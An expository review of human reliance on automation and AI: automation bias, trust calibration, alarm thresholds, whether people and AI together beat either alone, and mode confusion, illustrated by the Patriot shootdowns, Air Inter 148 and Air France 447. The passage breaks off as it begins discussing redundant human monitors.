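If people stop searching once they have the machine's answer, designers could withhold the answer until people have searched for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach, called "cognitive forcing", with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced such errors most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

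People can give up a correct answer after seeing a machine's wrong one, even when they committed to their own answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, and then decided again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer. In 15 of those 17 cases, the doctor judged that a source supported the model. The sources may have persuaded the doctors, or doctors already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously.

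A general increase in caution could also lead doctors to reject more good advice. In the same data, there were 171 decisions in which the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and in 61 of these the doctor did not adopt the model's answer. Doctors therefore lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The model was right in 87.5 percent of all decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time. A remedy helps only if it makes people more resistant to wrong advice without making them equally resistant to right advice.

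Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's also takes time, and it may not improve the final decision. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, so the AI still helped those who saw its opinion first.

Telling people to check did little in another experiment by Skitka's team, with 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect, and neither did training that told students they must verify. The added word could not help students notice events the aid did not announce, because it appeared only with an instruction. Students who learned about omission and commission errors followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as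 many unannounced events. Encountering a false diagnosis made students in the life-support simulation check more and made them less likely to accept the next one. Of the 44 students who had already encountered one, 2 followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

A more selective remedy is to flag the answers that people should doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights may have prompted doctors to think harder, or may only have shown them where the errors were.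 They would give false reassurance if all the models made the same mistake.

### Holding people accountable

People might also search more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that holding students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In the 1998 study of airline pilots, however, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because more careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible.

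Professional pilots are already accountable for their flying, which could explain why making them accountable to an experimenter had little further effect. The effect of accountability may also depend on what people are accountable for. If a hospital investigates doctors who wrongly overrule the software but excuses those who wrongly follow it, following it becomes the safer choice for the doctor. Holding doctors accountable for how well they examine each case avoids this problem, but someone has to record and review what each doctor examined, including in cases that ended well.

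### The Patriot shootdowns

Kahn and colleagues use US Army and Navy air defence incidents as a case study of automation bias. The best-known Army cases involve Patriot, a missile system that tracks and classifies approaching objects. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The following month another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

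In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The inquiry found the criteria for this classification too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat. The system also received no reply to its electronic identification signal. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

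In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control. Both findings show that requiring a person to approve a shot offers limited protection when that person has little time, little independent information and training that favours agreeing with the software.

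The shooting down of the Tornado does not establish that the Patriot crew were biased in the sense defined here. A commission error requires that contrary evidence was available to the person, and the crew's main independent check, the request for identification, seemed to confirm the threat. The crew also lacked their full communications equipment, so they knew less about other aircraft nearby. If the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. *What is Human in Judgment?* distinguishes an operator's bias from decisions made higher up in a military organisation. Much of this case belongs with those higher decisions, since commanders and designers had set the criteria, the training and the rules for firing. To judge whether Patriot crews deferred too readily to the system, investigators would also need to know how often crews held fire when it misclassified a friendly aircraft,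 and how much contrary evidence they had when they did.

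## Trust, over-trust and reliance

Patriot crews learned in training to trust their system, but people with only a minute to decide may follow a machine whether or not they trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act or following its recommendations. Trustworthiness is how capable the machine is in the situation at hand. A faulty software update can make a machine less trustworthy overnight, and its operators may trust it as much as before until they see it fail.

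In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust helps form an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. A pilot who trusts the autopilot and means to use it may still fly by hand if there is no time to set it up. Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to rely on someone, or as the act of relying. Lee and See object that this confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour.

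Calibration is the match between trust and the machine's capability. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. A person's trust can be well calibrated on average and still include both. Suppose a car's steering system handles 99 percent of bends on dry roads and 80 percent in heavy rain, and about a fifth of bends come in the rain. A driver who expects it to handle 95 percent in any weather is right on average, but over-trusts it in the rain and distrusts it on dry roads. In Lee and See's terms, this driver's trust has poor resolution, because a large change in capability produces little or no change in trust.

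Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for the behaviour of relying on automation too much, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Over-trust can lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse, but neither necessarily does.

People can rely heavily on automation they do not trust when the alternative looks worse. A pilot who has not landed by hand in a strong wind for years might give the autopilot an 80 percent chance of a good landing and themselves 60 percent. This pilot will use the autopilot for the whole approach while expecting it to do badly one time in five. Lee and See cite a driving study in which people had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves, a combination that increased their workload. An investigator who knew only that the pilot had left the autopilot on could not infer over-trust. How closely the pilot watched it would be better evidence,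 since Lee (1992) found in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

### How trust changes with experience

That finding comes from one of four experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run the plant manually or assign parts of it to three automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The experimenters introduced faults, some brief and some lasting.

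After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered over several trials. With a lasting fault, it kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Lee and See describe the effect of a fault as exponential, meaning that it shrinks by a constant proportion with each trial. If a fault lowers someone's trust by 5 points on a ten-point scale and each further trial leaves 60 percent of the remaining loss, the loss after *n* trials is 5 × 0.6ⁿ, or 3 points after one trial and about 1 after three. Because trust lags behind changes in the machine's reliability, operators may distrust a controller for some time after an engineer has repaired it.

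Operators lost trust only in the controller that had the fault, not in the whole plant. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered their trust more than a large but constant error, presumably because operators can correct for a constant error. If a heater always runs five degrees too hot, for example, they can set it five degrees lower.

Early failures have a lasting effect on trust. In studies that Lee and See review, people whose automation was unreliable at first trusted and used it less even after it improved, while trust held up better when the automation started well and then declined. One reason may be that people stop using a machine they distrust and so do not see it improve. This applies most to machines that carry out actions, such as a pump controller, which operators can observe only while it is running the pump. If a device instead highlights possible targets in a picture,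 operators can check its advice against the original picture even when they don't follow it. A small difference in initial trust could lead one operator to use a controller, see it work and trust it more, while another stays with manual control and learns nothing about it.

Researchers disagree about the order in which trust develops. Bonnie Muir predicted that people would first find a machine predictable, then dependable, and then have faith in it. Muir and Moray's 1996 experiment found the reverse order. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of that experiment in which faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See's explanation is that trust develops from whatever information people have. Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of what the machine was for, which gave them grounds for faith before they had seen it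 work.

People in Lee's experiments tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automatic controllers was low, and automatic control when the reverse was true, so trust alone did not explain their choices. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning toward manual or automatic control accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in use. Trust and self-confidence explain less than these figures suggest, because the model also included people's tendency to stay with the type of control they were already using.

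Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) disrupted people's manual control of the plant. Very few switched to the automatic controllers, and the rest kept manual control even when it led to catastrophic failure. In another experiment that Lee and See cite, the automation performed exactly as well as people did because it copied their behaviour, but they still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

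People who readily trust machines do not necessarily over-trust them. In a 1993 study by Singh and colleagues, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53 percent of the failures of a consistently reliable machine, compared with 19 percent for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's actual capability, but note that nobody has tested this explanation.

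### Alarms that sound and alarms that stay silent

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is taking no precautions as long as there is no warning. An operator's compliance should depend on how often an alarm signals a real hazard, and reliance on how often there is no hazard when the alarm is silent.

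These can be very different for the same device. For example, an alarm might monitor 10,000 cases, 1 percent of which involve a real danger, and detect 95 percent of the dangers but sound falsely in 5 percent of the safe cases.

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Alarm is silent | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16 percent, but silence is right in 99.9 percent of cases. An operator with good calibration would therefore doubt the alarm when it sounds and be confident when it doesn't. In general, if *b* is the share of cases with a danger, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

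*bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Even if the alarm caught every danger, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only to 17 percent, because the 495 false alarms come from the safe cases, which far outnumber the dangerous ones.

Ignoring such an alarm can be sensible. Suppose stopping a production line costs 10 and each danger costs 50 if nobody responds. Stopping for every alarm would cost 5,900, while ignoring them all would cost 4,750. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the loss prevented in each real danger is more than 6.2 times the cost of a response. A hotel fire easily meets that condition, so guests should leave the building even though five alarms in six are false. If a quick look costs 1 and always reveals whether the danger is real, the factory could look every time and stop the line only for the 95 real dangers, at a total cost of 1,540.

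Low compliance with alarms is disuse only when responding would have been worthwhile. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say that designers often set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the danger is.

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the sensor reading at which the alarm sounds, but the alarm will then miss more dangers. The table shows this for the same sensor, assuming that its readings in safe and dangerous cases follow bell curves of equal width.

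| Threshold | Dangers detected, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99 | 1,660 | 6% |
| Original | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Higher | 83 | 99 | 46% |

Lowering the original threshold catches four more dangers but adds 1,165 false alarms, or about 291 for each extra danger caught. Moving from the higher threshold to the original one adds only about 33 false alarms for each extra danger caught. The original setting is therefore the best of the three if missing a danger is between 33 and 291 times as bad as a false alarm.

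This calculation assumes that people respond to every alarm. If operators act on every alarm at the higher threshold, they will deal with 83 dangers. If they act on only half the alarms at the original threshold, they will deal with about 48. A designer who ignores how people react to false alarms may choose the more sensitive alarm and end up with less protection.

False alarms may also make people less willing to rely on an alarm's silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no aid, and others had an alarm that was perfect, prone to misses or prone to false alarms. The alarm prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Yet they tracked the target much worse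 during the silence before an alarm than students with the perfect alarm did. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses seem to reduce only reliance. However, the alarm system they used to test false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Students may have watched the gauge while the alarm was silent because they expected it to sound within seconds and need checking, rather than because they doubted that silence meant safety.

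In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) had sixty students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue signalled that a 3 was likely or a green cue signalled that it was not. In one group, green cues were right 90 percent of the time and red cues 75 percent. These students gave no weight to the green cues, although most of the errors were in the red ones. Compliance with red cues was about the same in groups that differed only in the accuracy of the green cues. People seem to judge a whole alarm system by its false alarms, even though silence and warnings call for separate judgements.

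### Whether a person and a machine beat the better of the two

The students in this experiment would have done better by copying the cues. In the groups with the most accurate cues, the scores correspond to about 72 percent correct answers without cues and 88 percent with them, assuming the students leaned towards neither answer. Copying the cues would have given about 93 percent. The students saw after every image whether they had been right, so they had plenty of evidence that they should follow the cues more.

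Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments on many different tasks, published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks that were scored differently. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

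Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the difference. The last column is the share of cases in which at least one of the two would be right if their errors were independent.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

In both the hotel-review and bird-classification tasks, people and AI together could have outperformed either alone, but they did so only when classifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two tasks differ in other ways.

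Most of the AI in those experiments is now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

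Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against the combination. If a person and a machine are equally good, chance error will usually make the higher of their two scores a little too high. With a standard error of 0.14 for each score, typical of an average over 50 people, the expected excess is about 0.08. That is too small to explain the average shortfall, but it could make a tie look like a loss.

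### When the machine is much stronger

An accurate machine is hard for a person to improve on. When the two agree on a yes-or-no question, the person keeps the shared answer, so only disagreements matter. The person and machine together do better than the machine alone if the person overrules it correctly more often than wrongly.

| Machine's accuracy | Only the person is right | Only the machine is right | Ratio |
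|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 1 |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 24.75 |

People who disagree with the 99 percent machine will lower its accuracy unless they are about 25 times as likely to insist on their answer when they are right as when they are wrong. Even perfect judgement about when to insist would add only 0.8 percentage points. The dermatology doctors who would have scored higher by always copying their language model faced a milder version of this problem.

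People may also correct a strong machine less. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct an algorithm less when it has a large advantage over them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Reading somewhat less carefully is reasonable when a machine is usually right, but these recruiters reduced their care too much.

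The value of adding a person to a machine depends on whether the person gets right the cases that the machine gets wrong. Campagner and colleagues found that the two together can outperform either alone despite some automation bias, provided that they make different errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result mathematically. If a person and an AI use much of the same information, the combination outperforms both only in a middle range of AI ability. Below that range, misuse of the AI does more harm than the AI does good, and above it, the AI does better alone. The range narrows as their information overlaps more. A doctor who has examined the patient may therefore add something to a strong AI that has seen only the scan, while a doctor who has seen only the same scan may add nothing.

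When people and AI do separate parts of a task, people don't have to settle every disagreement with the AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. *AutoAnalysis* found better results in experiments with some division of labour, measured both against people alone and against the better of people alone and AI alone. But it tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with divided work may differ in other ways, so the finding still needs checking in new experiments.

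There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved. The law may require a human decision, or the machine may be accurate on the measured task but not account for something else that matters. A person kept for those reasons does not need to overrule the machine on the task that the machine does better.

### Better calibration or more agreement

Designers often add explanations, hoping people will notice when the machine's reasoning is bad. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations, or of showing the AI's confidence, on how well people and AI performed together. In *AutoAnalysis*, however, people gained more from AI that provided explanations.

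That gain is measured against people working alone, so it could come from people agreeing with the machine, without any better judgement. In the example of the machine that is right 95 percent of the time and the person who is right 80 percent of the time, an explanation might change how often the person accepts the machine's answer when they disagree.

| | Accepts when the machine is right | Accepts when the machine is wrong | Final accuracy |
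|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Explanation that raises agreement | 80% | 80% | 92.0% |
| Explanation that improves calibration | 80% | 50% | 93.2% |

The explanation in the second row makes the person more accurate but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the machine later became unreliable, the same explanation would make the person less accurate. Experimenters can distinguish this kind of gain from better judgment of the advice only if they report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

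In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that explanations do not reliably help people see when a system will fail, and can lead people to rely on it too much or too little. People may also take the fluency of an output as evidence that it is correct. Lee and See describe an older example in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

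Telling people how reliable the machine is in the case at hand is more likely to help. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, brightness showed how reliable each source was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. In another, pilots who knew that a display of predicted flight paths was imperfect divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data. But a confidence display helps only if the machine's confidence is accurate, which may be one reason the 2024 analysis found no overall benefit.

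Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice, if people can understand when to rely on it. But the lost accuracy can be hard to make up. Suppose a designer replaces the machine that is right 95 percent of the time with one that is easier to understand but right only 90 percent of the time. The person who is right 80 percent of the time would have to settle more than 88 percent of their disagreements with the new machine correctly just to match the original machine working alone.

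## Confusion about what the machine is doing

People can trust a machine as much as they should and still misuse it because they are wrong about how it is set. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as a state in which a system has a given set of behaviours, goals and priorities. The same input can therefore have different effects in different modes. Pressing "call" on a phone normally starts a call, but it does nothing useful in airplane mode. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the machine is in, and a mode error is an action that would have been right in the mode the person thought it was in.

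Confusion about a machine's mode is different from being unaware of the outside situation or from a machine failure. Suppose a car has cruise control that keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, and the car is approaching a stationary queue. A driver who thinks the system is still on after a tap on the brake has switched it off is confused about the mode. A driver who knows the system is on but hasn't seen the queue is unaware of the outside situation. If the system is on and its radar fails, the machine has broken down. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input at different times.

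An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect. Mode confusion often leads to one, but a confused operator who never notices the machine's behaviour is not surprised. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding what it does, and predicting what comes next. Operators can therefore read the mode correctly from a display and still not expect what the machine does.

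Machines became harder to predict when they began to change modes without a command. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a crash at Bangalore in which an Airbus entered a mode called "open descent". Selecting a lower altitude normally gives the autopilot a new target, but within 200 feet of the previous target, the same action triggered this mode, which put the engines at idle and made the autopilot ignore the altitude limits the crew had programmed. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within that range. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

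### What airline pilots knew about their autopilots

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours flying aircraft with this kind of automation, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as second pilot and air traffic controller. The researchers designed the trip around situations likely to expose gaps in what pilots knew.

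| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 said at once that they would disconnect it |
| Name the two throttle indications that appear during takeoff | 5 named both |
| Say at what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew |
| Say how to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

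The abandoned takeoff shows why the mode matters. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines towards takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls the levers back and lets go, the levers move forward again. Above 64 knots, they stay where the pilot puts them. Three pilots knew how the throttle behaved but did not apply that knowledge when they described the procedure. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge "inert" and recommend training that requires pilots to use it.

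Most of these results come from asking pilots questions, so they show what the pilots understood rather than what they would do on a runway. Their actions are more direct evidence. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, without switching on a mode that would make the plane follow it. They did this nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. Experience seems to help with everyday operation, but experienced pilots still had trouble in rare situations.

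When the signal guiding the aircraft down to the runway failed, its indicators vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice. A disappearing symbol is a poor warning because it adds nothing new to the display to attract attention.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks. The study therefore does not show how often mode confusion occurs on ordinary flights, and a real second pilot might have caught some of the mistakes. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) describes a later full-flight simulation of the more automated Airbus A320. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and pilots seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all.

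### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320.

The pilots could set a descent by angle or by vertical speed, using the same control for both. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* explains that "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode, while the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute in the other. Sarter and Woods note that the two settings looked almost the same on the display.

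The rate that corresponds to an angle depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground:

vertical speed = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

At 140 knots, an aircraft descending at an angle of 3.3 degrees loses about 820 feet a minute. A descent of 3,300 feet a minute is four times as fast, at an angle of about 13 degrees. The aircraft would take 43 seconds to drop from 5,000 feet to the height of the crash, about 2,620 feet, at the faster rate, and almost three minutes at the slower one.

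*Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports that conversation on the cockpit recorder showed the crew intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft actually descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The matching digits make a mode error a natural explanation, and Aviation Safety Network presents it as fact. But the French commission's chapter on causes, which the FAA republished as *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), states that investigators considered several possibilities and could not establish the reason for the high rate with any certainty.

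| Possible explanation | Would the crew have mistaken the mode? | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| The crew did not change the mode, or tried to and failed | Yes | Quite probable |
| The crew mechanically entered the number from their briefing | Not necessarily | Quite probable |
| The button for changing mode was faulty | Yes | Very improbable |
| The equipment corrupted the number | No | Very improbable |

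The commission gave its "quite probable" rating to the first two explanations together, not to mode confusion alone. The matching digits do not show which explanation is correct, because they are also consistent with a faulty button. In that case, a breakdown would have caused the mode confusion.

Whichever explanation is correct, the crew also failed to notice that the aircraft was descending four times too fast, although the instruments showed this, along with an unusually low nose and rising speed. The commission thought that both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway after a late change of plan, and had left the descent entirely to the autopilot. They talked little and omitted many of the required checks. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. A clearer mode display might have prevented the wrong entry, but a routine comparison of height with distance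 could have revealed the fast descent whatever its cause.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain rested. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later.

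The disconnection also came with a change of mode. An Airbus's computers turn movements of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the wing and tail surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under the normal law, they stop the pilot from pulling the nose up so far that the aircraft stalls, meaning that the wings lose much of their lift. When the speed readings became inconsistent, the computers switched to an "alternate" law, under which the same stick movement could have different consequences. This law had no stall protection of that kind and made roll control more direct, while control of the nose's up and down movement stayed much the same.

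The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled. The recorders captured what each pilot did and said, but not what either believed.

| | On record | What investigators inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying | Kept raising the nose, later reduced thrust, and said "I have the impression we have speed" | May have feared flying too fast, and may have thought the aircraft could not stall |
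| Other pilot | Said they had lost the speeds, read out the change of law, told his colleague to descend and called the captain | May have suspected severe icing and begun to doubt other instruments |
| Computers | Rejected the speed measurements, changed the law and later displayed guidance for a climb | No beliefs to infer |

The guidance came from the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot which way to steer. The bars disappeared and came back several times. Earlier they had guided the pilot towards the cruising altitude, but when they returned shortly before the long stall warning, they were guiding him towards a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change. The BEA thinks the bars likely influenced the pilot flying, who may have taken them as a way to hold altitude. However, the bars cannot explain why the climb began, because he had started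 raising the nose before they changed mode.

The stall warning was also confusing. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, even though the stall was getting worse. The measured speeds had fallen so low that the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid, which silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose.

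The voice recording provides some evidence for the BEA's inferences beyond the error itself. Flach found that many explanations based on lost awareness lacked such evidence. Even so, mode confusion is only part of the explanation. One pilot had read out the change in flight control law, and neither recognised the stall, which was a condition of the aircraft rather than of its automation. Surprise, little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and a failure to share intentions also mattered. The pilots had lost common ground, and neither could easily see how the other was moving his sidestick.

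### Showing what the machine is doing

The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but no message gave this as the reason the autopilot had disconnected. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. The usual remedy for this kind of gap is transparency, which means the machine shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Here, a message such as "Autopilot off: speed readings disagree" would have given the reason, and a line showing the predicted path would have made the climb obvious.

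*Joint Activity Design Heuristics* recommends that displays always show the current mode, its goals and the conditions under which it will change. Sarter and Woods add that sound or touch can signal a change when people's eyes are busy, and that a display could show the machine's recent instructions and predicted behaviour. They also suggest fewer modes, which leaves less to explain.

Wickens describes air traffic experiments that tested whether transparency helps when automation fails. The 48 participants, all with some experience of air traffic control, used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Half also had a side view of the aircraft's paths, which the normal radar screen shows only from above. After a long run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have created a conflict with another aircraft. At this first failure, performance fell sharply for people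 without the side view and much less for those with it. The side view also improved awareness, as measured by SAGAT, and slightly improved performance when the advice was right.

This result suggests a way to avoid the lumberjack effect, because people handled the failure better without giving up any automation. But the side view also gave people a picture of altitude that they otherwise lacked, which might have helped them just as much without an automated aid. The experiments are therefore better evidence for showing people the data a machine uses than for explaining its reasons.

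Broader reviews are less encouraging. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* finds that transparency generally improves awareness, though some results depend on the design and the measure. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. These findings are compatible because awareness and performance are only loosely related. Ten studies may also be too few to detect a modest benefit.

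The average effect of transparency may hide large differences between people and tasks. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency helped people use automation more accurately only if they were good at controlling their attention. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information improved performance only when the machine also recommended a decision. Perhaps people could use the information to check a recommendation but had trouble using it to reach their own decision.

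Critics of transparency argue that operators under pressure already have too much to look at, and the Air France 447 accident is evidence for this. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. Messages replaced one another quickly on the screen, and the BEA found that reading them took time and attention away from flying. Yet none of the messages identified the problem with the speed readings. The crew needed one message that explained the others, so a better design could have shown them less information.

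Transparency also takes operators' time when nothing is wrong, because explanations, like other checks on a reliable machine, are usually unnecessary to read. Designers can save some of this time by keeping the current mode in view and letting operators open the detailed reasons when they need them.

### Machines without a list of modes

An autopilot's designers can list its modes and the conditions for switching between them, so a display can show which one is active. Some AI products have modes too. For example, a coding agent either asks for permission before acting or does not, and the user can check which setting is on. But the behaviour of the product's learned model also depends on its instructions and whatever else it has been given to read, and nobody has a complete list of the resulting states.

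*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how a model instructed to do a particular task may leave out an unexpected hazard that it would otherwise have reported. For example, a doctor might ask a model to measure a fracture on a scan and assume that it will also mention any tumour. The doctor's mistake resembles mode confusion, because the instruction has changed what the model does with the same scan. But no indicator shows the change, and the doctor may never have seen the model behave differently.

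A display can still show the instruction, the data the model used and its past and planned actions, but it cannot show which hazards the instruction has made the model likely to omit unless someone has tested for them. Developers could give the model the same scans under different instructions, some containing known hazards, and record what it leaves out. The display could then warn, for example, that the model often misses tumours when measuring fractures. Such tests cover only the instructions and hazards that someone thought to try, so the absence of a warning would not mean that the model had checked for all other hazards.

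## Whether more people catch more machine errors

Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls when it stalled, and neither recognised what was happening. Safety specialists still often recommend having a second person monitor automated systems, such as those in nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft. The idea comes from redundancy in engineering, which means having more than one component for the same job. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, give the standard calculation that if two independent components each fail one time in ten, both fail together one time in 100.

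A second person gives as much protection as the first only if they pay attention regardless of what the first person is doing, have information that isn't wrong in the same way, and are willing to speak up when they notice a problem.

### The arithmetic of a second person

Suppose an operator working alone misses 30 percent of a machine's failures. The table shows what happens with two such operators, first when all three conditions hold and then when each condition fails.

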